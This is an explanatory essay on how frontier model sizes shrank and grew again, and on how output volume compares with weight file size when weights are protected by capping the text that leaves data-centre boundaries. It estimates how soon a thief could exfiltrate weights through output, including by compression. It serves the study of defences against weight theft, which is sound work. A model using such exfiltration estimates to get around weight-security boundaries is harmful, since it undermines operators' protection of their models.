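Frontier language models grew rapidly up to GPT-4, then became smaller. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024), an article for the research group Epoch AI, describes an increase from 117 million parameters in GPT-1 to 175 billion in GPT-3 and about 1.8 trillion in GPT-4. In early 2024, that history made further rapid growth look likely. But Erdil estimated from prices and speeds that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion. He wrote that the GPT-4o estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but that both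 models were clearly much smaller than GPT-4.

The main weakness in the lifetime argument is that a better model need not be a larger one. The total computation over a model's life is roughly

6 × N × D + 2 × N × T

where N is the number of parameters used per token, D the number of training tokens and T the number of tokens processed in use. A larger N makes every token more expensive, both in training and in use, whereas a larger D adds only to the cost of training. If the developer expects a lot of use, the cheapest way to reach a given quality is therefore a smaller model trained on more text than the Chinchilla law recommends.

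Greenblatt knew that developers did this with cheaper models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, but he expected their best models to stay closer to 20 tokens per parameter. Erdil attributes the shift to the surge in demand after ChatGPT and GPT-4. Meta, for example, kept its Llama model at 70 billion parameters from version 2 to version 3 and used more compute to train it on more data. Developers also used distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one.

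Reasoning gave developers another reason to prefer small models. A model that generates ten reasoning tokens for every token the user sees has to run quickly and cheaply. OpenAI tried a very large model, GPT-4.5, but it disappointed. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI found it worse at coding than a smaller Claude model. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI went back to a smaller model for GPT-5 and put more effort into the later stages of training, partly because competition left little time to do the same with a larger model.

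Greenblatt later wrote that the trend towards smaller models made his proposal look somewhat less compelling. He guessed, with very low confidence, that OpenAI's o1-mini had only about 100 billion parameters. But he added that the trend mattered less than it seemed, because users don't usually need to see the models' reasoning. He thought the reasoning models o1 and o3 probably used more computation per token sent to users than the original GPT-4, even if they were smaller.

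Erdil's numbers can be used to estimate how much this helps. If a model is an eighth of GPT-4's size and writes ten hidden tokens for each visible one, each visible token takes 11/8, or about 1.4 times, as much computation as one from GPT-4, so the same chips send out less text. But the weights are eight times smaller. If the model sent out everything it wrote, its output would match the size of its weights 64 times sooner than GPT-4's would. Hiding the reasoning makes this take 11 times as long, which is still about six times sooner than for GPT-4.

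### Are models growing again?

Erdil expected models to start growing again. He gave an 80% chance that most of the next generation would have more parameters than GPT-4, and a 60% chance that sizes would then grow less than tenfold over three years. By his calculation, 2024 hardware could serve a model with 100 trillion parameters, but at about $3,000 per million output tokens. He guessed that most customers would get better value from a model with 1 to 10 trillion parameters that reasoned for longer.

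The few public figures are consistent with moderate growth in model size. For example, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* reports a doubling in parameters from Grok 4 to Grok 5.

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) calculates a minimum size for closed models from how well they recall well-known texts. The minimum rose substantially between generations at some companies, while others seemed to keep their models below a fixed limit.

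Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimated model sizes using factual questions of varying obscurity, because a model cannot work out an obscure fact and has to store it. An early version of the paper estimated that GPT-5.5 has about 9.7 trillion parameters, which would take up nearly 5 TB at 4 bits each. The later version gives ranges instead of single figures and calls the method coarse.

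File sizes have grown much less than parameter counts. Grok 5 would take up 3 TB at 4 bits per parameter, slightly less than GPT-4's supposed 3.6 TB at 16 bits. The largest files may therefore be about the same size as they were three years earlier.

The move from 16 bits to 4 cannot happen again because the formats providers use leave little room below 4 bits, so future growth in parameters should enlarge the files by about the same factor. Memory is also less of an obstacle than it was. A Vera Rubin rack has 20 TB of memory, and a 4-bit model with 20 trillion parameters would take up half of it.

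### What holds the output back

The total number of tokens processed has grown much faster than the text that leaves the servers, because agents read far more than they write. The known output shares come from services too different to show a trend, but even a modest decline in the share would slow the growth in output. If Google's output share had fallen from 20% to 5% while its total token count grew almost sevenfold, its output would have grown only about 1.7-fold.

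Part of the growth also comes from the companies' own use. Google's developers used half a trillion tokens a day in March 2026 and more than three trillion in May, according to Pichai. In Greenblatt's three-part data centre, most of this text would cross the boundary around the weights but not the outermost boundary.

Cheap models also handle much of the traffic, but this gives the most valuable weights only limited protection. Use of top models is growing too. According to Pichai, Google's Gemini 3 Pro processed three times as many tokens a day in its first months as its predecessor. Cheap models also catch up quickly. Gemini 3.5 Flash beat the older Gemini 3.1 Pro on almost all benchmarks, so a thief might well want its weights.

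Mixture-of-experts models help more reliably. Li found that the total number of parameters explained 67% of the variation in these models' factual knowledge, while the number used per token explained only 41%. Developers who want a knowledgeable model therefore have a reason to make the weights file larger even when they need to limit the computation per token.

### Growth at a rack, a site and a fleet

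A single rack's output grows only when the hardware or software improves, not when more customers use it. Those improvements have come quickly. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports that a Vera Rubin rack running DeepSeek-R1 delivers 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as a GB200 rack, which is two product generations older. A larger model offsets some of this gain because each token takes more computation.

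A site can grow by adding racks as well as by replacing them. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is a factor of 3.3 a year. A typical serving site probably grows more slowly, because some of this capacity goes to training and most sites are smaller than the record holder.

According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The largest companies have grown faster than the total, partly by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI expects gaining share to become harder within a few years, which would tie these companies' growth more closely to chip production.

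Google's API volume has grown 4.6-fold a year, faster than the world's computing power. Efficiency explains part of the difference. Google cut the cost of serving Gemini by 78% during 2025, so the same money bought about 4.5 times as much service. Revenue at the leading companies has grown about threefold a year, according to Epoch AI, which is slower than the growth in Google's tokens.

The projection below starts from an effective size of 1 TB and the current output of the example provider's best model. It assumes that text output grows 2.5-fold a year for a rack, 3.3-fold for a site and 4.6-fold for the fleet. The rack figure assumes that some of the hardware gain goes to larger models and longer conversations.

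The last three columns show how long it would take for the weight-equivalent time to fall below a day. The growth rate of 1.6-fold a year roughly matches the increase in download size from Kimi K2 in 2025 to Kimi K3 in 2026. The faster rate of 2.2-fold a year follows from Epoch AI's estimate that training compute grows about fivefold a year, because under the Chinchilla law the number of parameters grows with the square root of compute.

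| Boundary | Weight-equivalent time now | If the weights stay the same size | If they grow 1.6-fold a year | If they grow 2.2-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rack, plain text | 31 days | 3.7 years | 7.7 years | 27 years |
| One site, plain text | 2.5 days | 9 months | 15 months | 2.3 years |
| One site, compressed 22-fold | 55 days | 3.4 years | 5.5 years | 9.9 years |
| Fleet, plain text | 6 hours | already below | already below | already below |
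| Fleet, compressed 22-fold | 5.5 days | 13 months | 19 months | 2.3 years |

The formula behind the table is

years until below one day = ln(current time in days) / ln(output growth / weight growth)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the weights grow as fast as the output, the weight-equivalent time never falls.

The comparison depends most on how fast visible text grows. Suppose a site compresses its output and its model weights grow 1.6-fold a year. The time it takes to send out as much data as the weights contain falls below a day after 3.8 years if text grows 4.6-fold a year, but only after 18 years if text doubles annually. Both rates are plausible. If a provider's total tokens grow 4.6-fold a year, its visible text would only about double if that text's share of the total fell by a little more than half each year. Outsiders cannot tell which rate is closer to the truth from the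 combined token counts that large providers publish.

Errors in the starting figures matter less. A thief who could shrink the weights to 200 GB would cut the time for the compressed site from 5.5 years to 3.3. Compressing the output has a larger effect, delaying the same point from 15 months to 5.5 years, but this is a one-time gain and usage keeps growing.

A provider can also serve more customers without raising the output at each boundary, by opening new sites or dividing a large site into separately capped parts. The weight-equivalent time at each boundary then stays the same as the fleet grows. However, the weights are then held in more places that a thief could break into.
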